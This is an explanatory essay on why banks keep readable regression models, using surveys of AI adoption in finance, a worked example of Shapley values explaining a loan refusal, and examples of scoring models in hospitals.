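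The need to satisfy supervisors and the bank's own reviewers seems to have kept regressions in use for capital models. The rules require staff to be able to add their own judgement to a capital model, and validators have to challenge its design, which the EBA says is harder with a complex model. If the duty to explain refusals were the reason, regressions should be more common in lending decisions than in capital models, because applicants have a right to an explanation of a lending decision but no customer receives one of a capital calculation.

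The French Banking Federation's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* says that its member banks did not use sophisticated machine learning to calculate capital requirements because it was hard to interpret and implement, and because they didn't know whether the regulator would accept it. One member was considering a random forest to predict which borrowers in default would recover, because regression and a single decision tree had performed poorly. For that bank, accuracy could outweigh a preference for readable models.

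The evidence for this comparison is thin because the EBA received only 14 responses, eight of them from associations, and most described early experience or plans. The two kinds of model are also partly dependent on each other, because a bank's internal ratings have to play an essential role in its credit approvals. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) attributes the continued wide use of logistic regression and decision trees in credit scoring to regulators' demands for transparency. If this is right, those demands have kept equations in use, which is different from bringing them back after a bank has moved to something else.

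### Other reasons to keep a regression

Several other things favour regression in capital models, and the surveys don't separate their effects:

- Habit matters because a bank with an approved regression can simply keep it, while a replacement needs new documentation and perhaps new approval.
- Complex models usually need more data. Banks have few defaults to learn from in some portfolios, such as loans to large companies, and must base some capital estimates on long-run averages that newer data sources can't yet supply.
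- Validation takes longer and requires scarcer skills. Some banks told the EBA that they would need more tests, extra comparison models and more frequent checks.

Such problems also slow the adoption of AI elsewhere in finance. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were delaying new systems. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey that identified poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff as obstacles. A bank with any of these problems might keep its regression model even if nobody asked it for an explanation.

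Banks also use opaque models while keeping the regression. Some use random forests or boosted trees to choose which inputs go into it. Others build a machine-learning model as a challenger and compare its predictions with the regression's. A reply to the consultation published by the EBA describes another check, in which a bank trains a second model on whatever the first failed to predict, to see whether the first missed a pattern. The bank still submits an equation to its supervisor, but it may have used an opaque model to help decide what goes into that equation.

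### Post hoc tools in lending and insurance

British regulators have the best figures on which AI models financial firms use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, including 50 UK banks and 19 insurers, for the Bank's report *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Boosted trees made up 32% of reported AI uses, and transformers came second with 10%. Firms also used linear models, among many other types, but the survey gives no separate share for them or for points tables.

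Of the firms that used AI, 81% had a method for explaining it, and more than half had three or more. The most common were feature importance (72%), which ranks the inputs by their overall influence on a model, and Shapley values (64%), both of which are post hoc methods. Firms were therefore using explanation tools alongside opaque models, as one would expect if the demand for explanations had created a market for tools without changing the models. The survey isn't proof of this, since developers also use these tools to find their own mistakes.

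These figures are not shares of all lending models. Operations and IT accounted for the largest group of uses, at 22%, while retail banking accounted for 11% and general insurance for 10%. Some banks may not have counted an ordinary credit scorecard as AI. Insurers were especially likely to use AI, with 95% reporting some use, but the results do not show how many had replaced the linear formulas that insurers traditionally use to set prices.

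Evidence from the EU and the United States shows the same pattern. In the EBA's consultation, Shapley values were the most common tool (40%), followed by better documentation (28%), graphs (20%) and sensitivity analysis (8%). The EBA presents these figures as shares of 14 respondents, but 40% of 14 is not a whole number. The percentages would fit 25 mentions, ten of them for Shapley values.

FinRegLab, an American nonprofit research centre, found in *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) that banks and other lenders were using machine learning to assess borrowers, mainly because they expected more accurate predictions. The report drew largely on interviews, so it doesn't show how common this was. FinRegLab also reports that these lenders often depend on added tools to explain their models.

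### How Shapley values explain a refusal

The bank replaced the refused applicant's inputs with the averages of people who just pass. The gains in the network's score from replacing each of the three inputs on its own added up to more than the gain from replacing all three at once. Shapley values solve this problem by dividing the joint gain among the inputs so that the shares add up to it.

The gain from each input depends on which others have already changed. Missed payments add 0.83 points if the bank replaces them first, but 0.76 if it replaces them last. Three inputs can change in six different orders, and the Shapley value of an input is its average gain over all six:

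| Input | Gain if replaced alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Income | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Debt ratio | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.37 | 1.29 |

The Shapley values add up to the combined gain, so the bank can account for the whole difference between this applicant and the people who just pass. The reasons stay in the same order, and the letter doesn't change. Twenty inputs already have more than a million combinations, so the software can't always try them all and often uses a sample or a shortcut designed for a particular type of model.

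The bank gets a figure for each input, much like the points in its regression, so it has less reason to replace the network. But the figures apply to one applicant and one comparison group, and a loan officer couldn't use them to predict the next applicant's score.

Shapley values can also help a bank move to a readable model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) trained boosted trees on records from Lending Club, an American online lender, and used Shapley values to find the most useful inputs. Readable models with only ten inputs, 88.5% fewer than before, then performed about as well as the boosted trees. This experiment on existing data shows that a lender could switch to a readable model, but it does not document a lender doing so.

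### Larger models and more vendors

The British regulators repeated their survey in 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the main results:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from vendors | 33% | 39% |
| Vendors' share of the most important systems | 35% | 53% |

Firms do not appear to be moving toward short formulas. Foundation models made up 17% of systems in 2024, and generative AI, a similar but not identical category, made up 56% in 2026. The regulators caution against comparing the two years directly, because different firms responded and the scope changed.

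Most of this growth may lie outside the decisions that firms have to explain. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% used AI agents, but no more than 9% used them, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes. A firm can therefore adopt language models for coding and office work and still use a regression to decide on loans.

In a mid-2026 survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, 63% said they would consider accepting less transparency from AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*. The software companies SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the research, and executives who would consider the trade may not make it. Still, nothing in the answers suggests that legal duties have made executives insist on readable models.

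When a bank buys its model, the vendor decides whether to write it as an equation and whether to let the bank see it. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. In 2026, 34% of respondents named limited insight into vendors' systems as a major constraint on using them.

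### Hospitals

Doctors have used readable models for decades. For example, they estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat by adding up points. A 70-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes gets one point for his age and one for each condition. These scoring systems became popular because doctors can use them at the bedside without a computer, so their success is weak evidence of how explanation requirements affect software.

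Opaque models have spread where the data are images. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, where the software commonly uses neural networks to interpret images. Hospitals cannot buy a comparable product that does the same task with a short equation.

Hospitals have also bought equations that outsiders could not read. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a supplier of patient-record software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a form of logistic regression, like the bank's, but Epic treated it as proprietary. Researchers at the University of Michigan therefore had to test it by comparing its warnings with patients' records. In 2021 they reported that it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.
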